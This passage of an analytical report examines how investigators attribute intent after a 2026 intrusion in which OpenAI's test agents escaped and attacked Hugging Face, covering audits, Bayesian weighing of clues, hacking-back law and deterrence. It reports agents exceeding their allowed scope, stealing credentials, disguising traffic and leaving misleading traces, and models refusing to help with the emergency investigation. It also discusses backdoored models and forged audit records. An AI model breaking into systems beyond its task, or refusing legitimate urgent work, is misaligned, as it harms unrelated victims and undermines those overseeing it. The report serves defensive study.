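Answering that question takes people who can read internal messages, interview staff and follow up on odd entries. METR and Redwood had some of this access at OpenAI after the July intrusion, which let them trace the attack to the agents' own plans.

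On 29 September 2026, six American companies promised regular outside checks by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor assesses it independently, and a committee of independent directors receives everyone's reports.

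The White House announced dates on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim for the directors' committees to meet by then.

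The Accord creates no legal duties. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) quotes the president describing it as "self-policing". Each company hires its own auditor, so an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. The controls also focus on dangerous capabilities and on models that break into systems unexpectedly, as happened in July, so an auditor could check them well without looking for a backdoor that management had ordered.

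The directors' committee may be the most useful layer against a malicious executive, because it could receive a warning that the executive would rather suppress. But its members would need to hear from the auditor directly, and the auditor would need access to both the training data and the monitoring system. In January, Brundage and colleagues judged that audits could not yet rule out deception by the company, and a first round of audits on a few weeks' notice is unlikely to change that.

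### When openness is evidence of good faith

A developer's willingness to volunteer and pay for these checks can itself be evidence of its intentions. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls this a costly signal, meaning a statement or action that will bring the sender political, reputational or financial harm if it doesn't keep its word.

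CSET describes four kinds of costly signal. A company ties its hands when it publicly promises to test its models, because breaking the promise would embarrass it. Sunk costs are paid at the outset, for example for testing facilities. Installment costs are paid later, for example for continuing inspections. Reducible costs are also paid at the outset, but the company can recover them over time, as it may when it invests in models that are easier to interpret.

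A cost is informative only if honest and malicious developers respond to it differently. Let *V* be the value of being trusted, *c*ₕ the cost of the signal to an honest developer, and *c*ₘ its cost to a malicious one. The signal separates them if

*c*ₕ < *V* < *c*ₘ.

Suppose a developer gains 5 from being trusted, perhaps as profit from a government contract. An honest developer loses 2 by opening its records, mostly in staff time and trade secrets, so it opens them for a net gain of 3. A malicious developer would lose 10 because the records would expose the backdoor, so it keeps them closed to avoid a net loss of 5. The buyer can then tell the two apart just from who agrees to open their records.

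The result changes if the malicious developer can keep a second, clean set of records. Suppose producing the clean set costs 1 and showing it to the auditor costs 2.

| | Honest developer | Malicious developer, real records | Malicious developer, clean set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of trust | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cost of opening the records | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| Gain from opening them | 3 | −5 | 2 |

Now both developers open their records, and the buyer learns nothing from the fact that they did.

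Auditors can make the signal reliable again by making forgery risky. Suppose a developer caught with false records loses the trust worth 5 and faces a further penalty of 20. If auditors detect the forgery with probability *q*, the expected gain from forging is 5(1 − *q*) − 3 − 20*q*, or 2 − 25*q*, which is negative once *q* exceeds 8%. Auditors don't need a perfect method if the penalty is large. Signed logs, replayed training steps and interviews with staff could raise the chance of detection above 8%, but a company whose promise is voluntary may face a much smaller penalty than 20.

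The signal can fail in two other ways. If an honest developer would lose 6 by opening its records, because they contain private data or valuable secrets, it will keep them closed too, and a refusal will no longer be suspicious. CSET acknowledges this tension between openness and the need for privacy and security. Trust may also be worth more to the malicious developer than to the honest one. If a backdoor in a ministry's software is worth 15 to whoever planted it, a loss of 10 won't deter them.

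*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States could reassure rivals about powerful AI, describes two similar problems. An aggressive party can fake restraint while it is weak, then break its promise once it has more to gain. A sincere party can also change, because new people take charge or because power changes the people already there. Both problems apply to companies. An honest developer that opened its records in 2026 could have a new owner by the time it trains its next model, and the old records would contain nothing about the new owner's plans. A buyer should therefore give more weight to repeated inspections, which the developer has to pay for and pass again with each new model.

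## Weighing the evidence and choosing a defence

An investigator who has read the logs, questioned the model and seen some of the developer's records usually has several clues but no proof. The investigator must then estimate from all the clues together how likely it is that somebody meant harm, and decide what to do. Some defences are worth using on a slight suspicion, while others make sense only when malice is almost certain.

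### Why most alarms are false

The base rate is the proportion of malicious systems among all those an observer meets. Suppose 1 agent in 1,000 is malicious, and a detector flags 95% of malicious agents and 1% of benign ones. A flagged agent is then about 9% likely to be malicious, not 95%. Among 100,000 agents, 100 are malicious, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 benign agents, so only 95 of the 1,094 flagged agents are malicious.

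Bayes' rule gives the same answer and can handle more than one clue. In its odds form, it is

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so odds of 1 to 4 mean a probability of one in five. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the agent is malicious, divided by the probability of seeing it if the agent is benign. Here the odds start at 1 to 999 and the ratio is 95% divided by 1%, or 95. Multiplying the two gives new odds of 95 to 999, a probability of 8.7%.

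In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) applied this reasoning to software that detects intruders and concluded that false alarms limit its performance. The paper gives the example of a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

The agent example shows why false alarms matter so much. If the detector caught every malicious agent instead of 95%, only 9.1% of flagged agents would be malicious. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1%, with detection still at 95%, would raise that share to 49%.

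The probability that an alarm indicates malice also depends on where it is triggered. If 1 in 10 agents that reach a decoy server is malicious, an agent that triggers the alarm there is 91% likely to be malicious.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma. Acting on every alarm is expensive because so many are false, but a company that ignores alarms gets no benefit from its detector. The paper proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise. A second alarm can be worth waiting for. If it comes from a detector that is just as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, it raises the probability of malice from 9% to 90%.

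### Three clues from July

An investigator can use the same method to weigh clues like those Hugging Face found in July 2026. Suppose the only two explanations are that somebody sent the agent to do harm or that a developer's test escaped. Before July, escaped tests that attacked strangers were almost unheard of, so the investigator might start with odds of 50 to 1 in favour of malice. These odds and all the percentages below are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often such clues appear.

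| Clue | Chance of seeing it if somebody meant harm | Chance of seeing it if a test escaped | Likelihood ratio for malice | Probability of malice so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 98% |
| Harness made for security research | 20% | 80% | 1/4 | 93% |
| Apparent decoy activity | 60% | 30% | 2 | 96% |
| Only customer content opened was five datasets apparently linked to hacking benchmarks | 2.5% | 50% | 1/20 | 56% |

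The table omits stolen credentials because their likelihood ratio is about 1, so finding them barely changes the odds, even though they look alarming.

Hugging Face's statement of 16 July mentioned the first two clues but not the benchmark datasets. On these numbers, a reader of that statement would have been right to put the probability of malice at 96%. Hugging Face published the dataset clue on 27 July. That clue is strong evidence of a test, but the starting point strongly favours malice, so the two explanations end up about equally likely.

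The decoy clue gets a low ratio because an agent can leave misleading traces without trying to deceive anyone. Lee's article for SANS describes logs full of evidence that the agents had partly invented.

The starting odds matter as much as the clues. Several companies' tests have now reached real targets, so an investigator who found the same evidence today might start with odds of 10 to 1. With those odds, the three clues would leave a 20% chance of malice.

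### Counting the same clue twice

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if each clue adds something new. An investigator might count the dataset clue as two, because some datasets seemed to come from ExploitGym and others from CyberGym. Applying the ratio of 1/20 twice would lower the probability of malice from 56% to 6%. But an intruder who wants one benchmark's solutions will probably want the other's too, whether or not the intruder is malicious, so the second clue adds little.

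The second ratio should be conditional on the first clue. Suppose that, after opening one benchmark's datasets, a malicious intruder would open the other's 80% of the time and an escaped test would do so 90% of the time. The second ratio is then 8/9, and the probability of malice falls only to 53%.

The match that led OpenAI to its own agents on 20 July also included clues that depended on each other. OpenAI had found the stolen credentials in the outside storage account, so anyone using the account would probably have had them. The account and the credentials together were therefore only slightly stronger evidence than either one alone. The name of an OpenAI server in Hugging Face's evidence added more, because it did not come from the account's files.

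Clues are more likely to be independent when they come from different kinds of source, since forging a log entry, for example, does not change an aerial photograph. Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, describe the investigation of Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions into American government and university networks that came to light in 1998. Investigators combined forensic data with intercepted communications, human informants and old aerial images, which they checked for new communications equipment on suspects' buildings.

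An investigator can also count a suspicion twice. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi officials who trace an attack to local Shia activists and assume that Iran ordered it, though the evidence does not show this. A general suspicion of Iran may belong in the starting odds, but it shouldn't also make each ambiguous clue look like a sign of Iranian involvement. The same risk arises with AI companies from a rival country. Schneier wrote that the July intrusion would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company, although the logs could have been identical.

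### Allowing for planted evidence

A clue is weaker evidence if it might be a false flag, and Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much weaker. Suppose 10% of malicious operators would disguise an attack as an escaped test by opening only benchmark datasets. The chance that a malicious operator produces this clue then rises from 2.5% to about 12%, and the likelihood ratio rises from 1/20 to about 1/4. After all three clues, the probability of malice is 86% instead of 56%.

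A clue that can be faked is also limited in how much it can prove. If 10% of malicious operators would plant it, finding it can raise the odds that a system is benign by at most a factor of ten, even if every benign system has it.

In July hardly any criminal would have thought of posing as a runaway test, because the public had not yet heard of one. Criminals have heard of one now, so the same clue is weaker evidence. It still deserves some weight, because a thief who opens only benchmark datasets has to leave everything else behind. Investigators should generally give more weight to clues that an attacker could fake only by sacrificing something.

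Rid and Buchanan found that investigators often rely on clues that are easy to fake, such as the language in an attacker's files or the attacker's working hours. American prosecutors, for example, observed that a group of Chinese military hackers kept Shanghai office hours and switched off their systems' communications at lunchtime. AI agents weaken both clues further, because an agent can write in many languages and work at any hour. Rid and Buchanan consider attackers' mistakes the most convincing published evidence. One hacker forgot to switch on an anonymising service and exposed a real internet address.

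### Saying how sure you are

An analyst then has to explain the result to someone who will act on it. Rid and Buchanan argue that attribution is a matter of degree, and that analysts should report it in words that express probability. They also warn that certainty usually falls as the questions move from technique to motive. For example, an analyst may be able to tell from logs exactly how an intruder got in, but rarely why.

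*Analytic Standards* (2015, amended 2022), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), gives American intelligence agencies a common scale of seven probability bands, from "almost no chance" (1% to 5%) to "almost certain" (95% to 99%). On this scale, malice is "very unlikely" for the flagged agent, at 9%. For the July intruder, an estimate of 96% makes malice "almost certain", and one of 56% makes it only just "likely".

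ODNI separates likelihood, which is about the event, from confidence, which is about how good the evidence and reasoning are. It bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. An analyst reporting on 16 July might have written: "Somebody almost certainly sent this agent to do harm. We have low confidence in this judgement because we do not know which model it used." Readers would learn from the second sentence that a single new clue could change the estimate a great deal, as the datasets did.

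ODNI also tells analysts to state their assumptions, consider other explanations and possible deception, and say what evidence would change their minds. The last requirement would have been particularly useful in July. If a report had listed "signs that the agent was taking a test", investigators would have known what to look for.

The scale has problems in practice. The National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence officers, says that agencies have used confidence levels inconsistently because the standards never defined them. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who has written and edited thousands of assessments says that only a tiny percentage used the scale. The analyst proposes four broader bands, arguing that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points.

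Rid and Buchanan's deeper objection is that no routine can calculate or automate attribution, and that mathematical formality can hide a lack of insight. This applies to the calculations above too. An investigator who reported a 55.6% chance of malice would indeed be claiming more precision than the evidence allows. But an investigator who avoids numbers still has to combine the clues, and can still forget the base rate or count a clue twice. The arithmetic makes those mistakes easier to see. A sensible investigator would try several plausible sets of numbers and report a range, which for the July clues might run from 20% to 86%.

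### How much certainty an action needs

Whether a 9% chance of malice is enough to act on depends on the action. Let *p* be the probability that a system is malicious, *C* the cost of acting against it if it is benign, and *L* the loss from not acting if it is malicious. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, and not acting has an expected cost of *pL*. Acting is therefore better when

*p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

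Doctors use the same formula to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives Pauker and Kassirer's original version, in which a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + *B*/*H*). *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who is ill, and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who isn't. Replacing *B* with *L* and *H* with *C* gives the formula above.

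The flagged agent has an 8.7% chance of being malicious. Its target could block it or retaliate against the machine it came from.

| | Blocking | Retaliating |
|---|---|---|
| Cost if the agent is benign (*C*) | 1 | 200 |
| Loss from not acting if it is malicious (*L*) | 50 | 20 |
| Probability of malice needed | 2% | 91% |
| Expected cost of acting at 8.7% | 0.9 | 183 |
| Expected cost of not acting at 8.7% | 4.3 | 1.7 |

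The target should therefore block the agent and not retaliate. The harm figures are illustrative, but the large gap between the two thresholds is realistic, because a mistaken block delays somebody's work, while a mistaken counter-attack may damage an innocent company's machines. *L* is also smaller for retaliation, because it rarely recovers what the victim has lost. Whether retaliation is legal is a separate question.

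Starting from odds of 1 to 999, a target needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 20 to justify blocking, and the detector's ratio of 95 is more than enough. To justify retaliation, the target would need a ratio of about 10,000. Very few of the clues investigators find in logs could be that strong, especially after allowing for false flags.

A defender can often check further before deciding. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) gives two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. A doctor should do nothing below the lower threshold, treat at once above the higher one, and run a test first in between.

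Suppose the flagged agent handles a hospital's bills, so that blocking it by mistake would cost 20 instead of 1. The threshold for blocking rises to 29%. The probability that the agent is malicious is only 8.7%, so the hospital should leave it running, at an expected cost of 4.3. Now suppose the hospital can also run a second, independent check that costs 0.5 and is as accurate as the first. If it blocks the agent only when this check confirms the alarm, the total expected cost, including the check, falls to 0.9. The check has to be quick, though, because an agent can do a lot of damage while the hospital investigates.

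Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same harm twice, once in the probability and once in the losses. A security team makes this mistake if it decides that an agent is probably malicious because an attack on the power grid would be terrible, and then gives that attack a very high *L*. The severity of the possible damage is a reason to act on weaker evidence, but it doesn't make malice more likely.

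### Defences that don't depend on intent

Many of the most useful defences don't require a verdict on anybody's purpose.

| Measure | Does it depend on intent? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the security hole | No | Anyone can use the hole |
| Revoking stolen credentials | No | They work for whoever holds them |
| Isolating or rebuilding machines | No | The intruder's code is a danger whoever left it there |
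| Notifying others | Partly | Affected people need to know in any case, but the right advice depends on whether a criminal has their data |
| Prosecuting | Usually | Many offences require a particular state of mind |
| Banning a vendor | Yes | The vendor may have planned the attack, or one of its customers may have misused its model |
| Choosing a model for sensitive work | Yes | The model may not have done anything wrong yet |

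By 16 July, without knowing who was responsible, Hugging Face had closed the paths the intruder used, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the affected credentials and put stricter controls on its server clusters.

Responders at Hugging Face found scattered code that they couldn't distinguish from rootkits, which are tools for hiding an intruder's control of a machine. Much of it was benchmark code. According to SANS, the responders rebuilt roughly a third of the company's infrastructure from clean copies instead of examining each piece of code. This let them avoid determining what each piece was for, which would have been slow.

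They were also wise to replace credentials without waiting for proof that the intruder had taken each one. noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators recovered after working out how the agents disguised their traffic. A company that replaced only the credentials found in the first search would have left most of the stolen ones usable.

Longer-term defences also work regardless of intent. noze traces the most serious step of the intrusion to a shared account misconfigured with administrator rights over several clusters. A thief, a spy or a runaway test could have used that account. The SANS Internet Storm Center recommends isolating systems that run code, giving each account as few permissions as possible and using short-lived credentials. Elastic, which sells security software, says its existing rules cover the kinds of behaviour seen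 in July.

### Should defenders ignore intent altogether?

There is a good case for judging an agent only by its actions. A victim can usually establish actions sooner and more reliably than motives, and the damage is the same whatever the motive. A rule based on actions is also harder to evade by lying about one's purpose. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign got help from Claude by claiming to be defenders, but that claim would not work against a system that blocks any unauthorised attempt to copy a password database.

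An assumption of good intent can also make people careless. OpenAI's alert of 27 June was for a port sweep, in which a program checks many machines for services it can connect to. Intruders often do this before an attack. Staff let the test continue once they knew it was the company's own. They were right that nobody meant harm, but a rule based on actions would probably have stopped the test.

Forrester, a research company that advises businesses, argues that security teams need to understand intent. It distinguishes five sources of intent: the agent's maker, the organisation that deployed it, the user's role, the user and the agent itself. It says security leaders may now have to choose between starting a full incident response and filing a routine request to correct the agent's behaviour. Separating the five sources helps teams decide what to fix, but OpenAI's experience suggests that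 offering this choice is dangerous. When a company's own agent breaks into other systems, the company needs to contain it before correcting it.

Judging actions alone works less well when two agents do the same thing and only one has permission. Defenders can often tell them apart without inferring intent, by checking whether the system's owner authorised the work. This check fails when an outsider hijacks an authorised agent, because the agent still has the owner's permission while working for the outsider.

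Intent also helps a victim predict what will happen next. OpenAI could stop its agents by ending the tests and shutting down the models, whereas a spy is likely to return. Rid and Buchanan describe a Chinese military hacking group that stopped for 41 days after a security company exposed it, and didn't return to its usual level of activity until almost 160 days after the exposure. A victim who thought such a pause was permanent might relax too soon. The motive also affects what is likely to happen to stolen data, since a developer can agree to delete it but a criminal may sell it.

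### The cost of shutting out honest agents

If a website sets a low threshold for blocking, most of the agents it blocks will be benign. In the earlier example, the detector flags 999 benign agents and 95 malicious ones, so the site turns away more than ten benign agents for each malicious one. Blocking is still worthwhile if each mistaken block causes a loss of 1, because the mistakes cause a total loss of 999 while the correct blocks prevent losses of 4,750. If each mistaken block causes a loss of 5, the mistakes cause a total loss of 4,995 and blocking does more harm than good.

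The site's owner may not notice the harm of blocking a benign agent, because much of it falls on other people. The owner loses a visitor, but the person using the agent may miss a medical appointment or a deadline. An owner who considers only their own losses will therefore block too many agents. A similar problem arose when commercial models refused to help Hugging Face with its investigation. The provider lost little by refusing one request, but Hugging Face was in the middle of an emergency.

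Defenders can often reduce the harm from a mistake by using a milder measure. A site can let a suspicious agent read pages but not change anything, slow it down, or ask its user to confirm a purchase. It can also offer a quick way to appeal. These measures lower *C*, so the site can use them on weaker evidence, but they stop less of the harm if the agent is malicious.

### Buying a foreign open-weight model

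A buyer considering a foreign model with downloadable weights faces the same kind of choice. Suppose the buyer tests the model, finds nothing, and puts the chance of a harmful backdoor at 1%. Here *C* is the cost of rejecting a harmless model, and *L* is the loss from using a malicious one.

For a company in a security emergency, rejecting the model might do 10 units of harm, because the alternative is days of manual work. If a backdoor could do 20 units of harm, the company should reject the model only when the chance of a backdoor exceeds 33%. At 1% it should use the model, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2. A defence ministry that wants a model to write code for weapons might suffer only 5 units of harm from choosing a slightly worse one, but 1,000 if the code contained deliberate flaws. Its threshold is about 0.5%, so it should reject the same model on the same evidence.

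The buyer can also make a backdoor less damaging by running the model on its own machines, as Hugging Face did. Cutting the model off from the internet makes it much harder for a backdoor to send secrets out. It doesn't stop the model from writing insecure code or overlooking a particular attacker in the logs, so people or other models have to check its work for these problems.

A domestic model may also contain a backdoor, and if the vendor runs it, the buyer has to send its data to the vendor. Forrester notes that companies have come to depend on their providers' safeguards and can lose access to them. A supplier can't remotely withdraw weights that a buyer has already downloaded. A fair comparison therefore requires estimating the likelihood and severity of harm from each available model, and a model's country of origin is only one piece of evidence about that likelihood.

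## Deciding whether to strike back

A company that has shut out an intruder may also want to identify it, recover stolen data or disable the machines it used. Doing this by acting on computers outside the company's own network is called hacking back. The company needs more evidence for a response that would do more harm to a wrongly suspected person. Wiping a disk, for example, does far more harm than putting a hidden marker in a stolen file.

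### From tripwires to counter-attacks

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Morris broke with his worm, forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. It also forbids intentionally damaging one by sending it a program or command, and "damage" includes any impairment of data. Aspen Digital points out that the act also covers foreign computers that affect American commerce, and that a good motive is probably no defence. The act therefore protects an attacker's machine in much the same way as anyone else's.

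In *Cyber Offense*, Raghavan, Engelking and Tang (2026) offer companies the rule of thumb that measures inside their own network are generally lawful and legal risk begins at its edge. The table combines their view with Aspen Digital's and covers companies acting without court or government approval.

| Response | What the company does | Position under the CFAA |
|---|---|---|
| Tripwire | Plants a file on its own network that raises an alarm when an intruder opens it | Generally lawful |
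| Self-encrypting file | Makes data unreadable when an intruder takes it | Probably lawful |
| Beacon | Hides code in a file that reports from the thief's machine after the theft | Disputed, probably unlawful |
| Entry for evidence | Gets into the attacker's machine to copy logs or retrieve stolen data | Unlawful without permission |
| Booby trap | Hides code in a file that wipes the machine of whoever steals it | Probably unlawful |
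| Disabling the machine | Floods it with traffic or infects it with malware | Unlawful |

Beacons are the hardest case. Aspen Digital sets out a possible defence that the victim did not "intentionally access" the thief's computer, because the thief moved the file and the victim sent it no commands afterwards. But the victim planted the code so that it would run on somebody else's machine, and courts have read "access" very broadly. Aspen Digital suggests that the government could authorise a company's beacon and then take down the server itself.

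Even a lawful beacon can lead to the wrong person. In July one of OpenAI's agents downloaded a 731-megabyte private file to a machine it had taken over. If the file had contained a beacon and the agent had opened it there, Hugging Face would have received the address of that machine, which belonged to another victim.

The same problem makes the last step in the table dangerous. Attackers often work through hijacked office servers, home devices and rented cloud machines. Raghavan and colleagues warn that disabling one cloud virtual machine may affect the physical equipment it runs on, which other customers share. An innocent owner could then sue the company that struck back.

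A company that wants to disable an attacker's servers lawfully can ask a court for an order. In 2020, Microsoft obtained an emergency order against Trickbot, a large malware operation, by alleging violations of copyright, trademark and other laws. It then disabled the internet addresses of Trickbot's control servers. In September 2025, it used another order to seize 338 websites belonging to a service that stole Microsoft passwords.

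A judge's approval doesn't prevent every mistake. In 2013 Microsoft worked with the FBI, under a civil seizure warrant, to disrupt about 1,400 networks of hijacked computers that criminals had built with a toolkit called Citadel. IR Global's *Is The Cyber Posse A Good Idea?* (2026) reports that the operation drew criticism for harming innocent third parties. But to get a court order, a company must show its evidence to someone with no stake in the dispute.

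### Hugging Face's counter-intervention

Hugging Face obtained evidence from a machine outside its network. In the summary that Schneier quotes, the company wrote that it had retrieved some of the agents' logs from their "external launchpad" during "our counter-intervention to stop the intrusion". The company based its reconstruction of the attack on those logs.

The attack came from a system whose owner had no part in it. According to OpenAI, the system was an application for the CyberGym benchmark that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had put online. It required no password, and one agent exploited it to gain full control of the customer's container, the isolated space in which the application ran. Willison (2026) quotes Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, as saying that the customer's setup let "anyone on the internet" run code there. Modal's own platform was not breached.

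Hugging Face's summary gives neither the method it used to retrieve the logs nor the legal authority for doing so. The company had told law enforcement about the intrusion by 16 July, but reporting a crime does not authorise the victim to enter another computer. There are at least three possibilities:

- Modal or its customer supplied the logs or gave permission. This would be the simplest explanation, and it would raise no obvious problem under the CFAA.
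- Hugging Face used the same open application as the agents. A court might then have to decide whether leaving it open to everyone amounted to permission, and whether that permission extended to somebody else's logs.
- Hugging Face reached the machine through its own private network. OpenAI reports that agents had used stolen credentials to connect the CyberGym machine to that network. The victim might then have had a route to the machine, but it would still have been entering a computer that belonged to someone else.

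Nothing published so far shows which of these happened, so it would be unfair to accuse Hugging Face of hacking back illegally. Copying logs was also a restrained response. Wiping the launchpad instead would have damaged an innocent customer's system and destroyed the best record of the attack.

Some of the most effective ways to stop the intrusion were available inside Hugging Face's own network. The agents controlled the company's hijacked servers through a public dataset on its site, and a program on each server checked that dataset for new commands every five seconds. Hugging Face could lawfully remove the dataset without knowing who had put it there.

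### The August memorandum

The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a memorandum President Trump signed on 12 August, will allow private companies to hack foreign criminals on the government's behalf. The companies may secretly enter computers to collect information, or disrupt and destroy systems, both of which would normally be crimes.

Only American companies that the government has vetted may take part, and each needs a contract with the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security. The departments can require a bond of at least $1 million, which a company forfeits if it breaks the contract. Victims gain no right to strike back, but they can pass information to a participating company, which may then propose an operation.

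Two directors, one from each department, must review every proposal and give written approval and direction before the company acts. They may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that would count as a use of force or an armed attack under international law.

The target must be a foreign group that commits computer-enabled crime against American people, interests or government bodies. It must not be part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under a foreign government's direction. Because of the word "wholly", a group that takes some orders from a state but also steals for itself could still qualify.

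The memorandum also tells officials to presume that a foreign group is independent of any government unless "clear intelligence" shows a connection. Cooper and Chertoff (2026), in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, think this probably reflects the difficulty of proving links between states and the criminals they use as proxies. That difficulty is real, but the presumption favours action when the evidence is unclear. The July operation against Taiwan's government shows the danger. It looked like espionage, but nobody has published proof that a state was involved. If the same group had attacked an American company, officials without better intelligence would have had to treat it as an ordinary criminal gang.

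Under the memorandum, a company must stop if it finds that an operation has gone beyond what the directors approved, for example by accidentally targeting an American, a computer in the United States, or a computer under an American's control. It must also follow procedures that limit what collected information it can keep, and immediately notify the programme's coordination centre, which informs the Justice Department. Because these steps come after the mistake, they can limit the damage but can't prevent the mistake.

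A presidential memorandum can't amend the CFAA. Cooper and Chertoff explain that the programme appears to rely on an existing exception for the "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" of a law enforcement or intelligence agency. No court has directly decided whether this exception protects a private company working for such an agency. The memorandum also leaves open what happens if an operation breaks a state's or a foreign country's law, and who pays if an innocent third party sues.

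Cooper and Chertoff see a particular risk for companies that use AI agents in these operations. An agent that goes beyond its orders is by definition outside the government's supervision, so the exception may not cover its conduct. A programme for fighting criminals could then lead to an intrusion like the one in July, with a company's agent breaking into a system that nobody had approved as a target.

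The directors had 60 days, until 11 October, to establish operating procedures. On 15 October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that the administration was still arranging to staff the programme's leadership, and that payment and protections for participating companies remained unresolved. The procedures do not seem to be public, and parts of them may never be, because the workflow and the rules for choosing targets have to follow a classified annex. The directors' first report to the White House is due in early February 2027.

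### Applying the rules to July

The Hugging Face intrusion happened a month before the memorandum, but it is a useful test of the memorandum's rules. Suppose the programme had existed on 16 July, when Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was.

On the illustrative figures used earlier, the probability that somebody meant harm was then about 96%, above the 91% needed to justify retaliation. Retaliating would still have been wrong, because a counter-attack also requires confidence that a particular machine belongs to that person. An investigator who was 96% sure of malice but only 30% sure whose server it was would have at most a 30% chance of hitting the right target.

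The directors should also have rejected a proposal on 16 July because nothing Hugging Face had disclosed showed that the attacker was foreign. The presumption would not have helped, since it applies only once officials have identified a foreign group. But an official who already suspected foreign criminals could easily have misapplied it by assuming both that the group was foreign and that it was independent of any government.

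The available targets were poor too. The launchpad was a customer's machine at an American cloud company, and Hugging Face's investigation also found the name of an OpenAI server. An operation against either would probably have reached an American system, and the company carrying it out would have had to stop as soon as it realised this. There was also no attack left to interrupt, because the last action that Hugging Face recovered took place on 13 July.

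The answer was simpler by 21 July, because OpenAI had announced that its own models were responsible, and an American company cannot be a target under the programme. Hugging Face also didn't need a counter-attack, since sharing information with OpenAI had achieved more than disabling the launchpad could have. OpenAI began shutting down its ExploitGym tests on 20 July. By 23 July it reported that it had stopped all work running on that family of internal models, and on 25 July it ended all training and use of the research model that had driven the attack.

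Hugging Face could still have gone to court, since the CFAA lets victims sue for damages and for an order to stop the conduct. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* concludes that the act would probably have prohibited the agents' actions if a human had performed them. It is less clear whether Hugging Face would have won, because the law is still unsettled on whose intent counts.

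### When retaliation deters

A counter-attack might be worth its risks if it discouraged later attacks. Economists and political scientists have studied how well retaliation deters attacks when the victim can't be sure who attacked. The best-known model is in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020).

The model has one defender and several possible attackers. At most one of them gets an opportunity to attack, and only that attacker knows how much it would gain. The defender then receives a signal, such as an alert or an intelligence report, which may name the right attacker, name the wrong one, miss the attack or raise a false alarm. Finally, the defender decides whether to retaliate and against whom.

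The defender wants to punish only the guilty. Let *y* be the benefit of retaliating against the right party, and let a mistake cost 1, so that hitting the wrong party is worth *y* − 1. If *β* is the probability that the suspect is guilty, the expected benefit of retaliating is

*βy* + (1 − *β*)(*y* − 1) = *y* − (1 − *β*).

The defender therefore retaliates when *β* is greater than 1 − *y*. If *y* is 0.3, for example, the defender has to be more than 70% sure.

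An attacker that would gain *x* from attacking, and lose 1 if the defender retaliated, attacks when

*x* > *r*₁ − *r*₀.

A potential attacker faces retaliation with probability *r*₁ if it attacks and *r*₀ if it doesn't. False alarms weaken deterrence by raising *r*₀, since one that expects punishment either way has less reason to hold back.

One suspect's aggression can protect another. Suppose A and B are equally likely to attack, and the signal names the right one 80% of the time. When it names A, the defender is 80% sure that A did it and retaliates. Now suppose B becomes three times as likely to attack as A. More of the signals that name A are then mistakes about B, and the probability that A is guilty falls to

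0.8 / (0.8 + 3 × 0.2) = 57%.

This is below the 70% threshold, so the defender stops retaliating against A. A can now attack more freely, which makes B look less suspicious. Baliga and colleagues prove that this feedback doesn't go on forever, and that the game has exactly one equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which nobody gains by changing course.

Runaway tests could have a similar effect. Each time an agent escapes from a test, investigators have more reason to attribute the next incident to a careless developer and less reason to suspect a criminal with a similar agent. Developers that let their agents stray may therefore make criminals harder to deter, even if they quickly repair the damage their own agents cause.

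Better detection can strengthen or weaken deterrence, depending on what improves. Baliga and colleagues find that it strengthens deterrence when the defender catches more attacks without making the attackers any harder to tell apart, reduces false alarms, or replaces wrong identifications with no identification. Surprisingly, then, missing an attack can be better than blaming the wrong party. In the example, if the 20% of attacks now blamed on the wrong party went unnoticed instead, every signal pointing to A would be right. The defender could then retaliate against A with confidence, however aggressive B became.

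Detecting more attacks can backfire when it's hard to tell who was behind them. Suppose A and B each make ten attacks. An old detector catches eight of A's and two of B's, all with the same alert, so there is an 80% chance that A caused any given alert. The defender retaliates against A every time. A new detector catches eight attacks by each, again with the same alert. The chance that A caused a given alert is now 50%, so the defender retaliates against nobody. The defender detects six more attacks than before, but A no longer has to fear retaliation.

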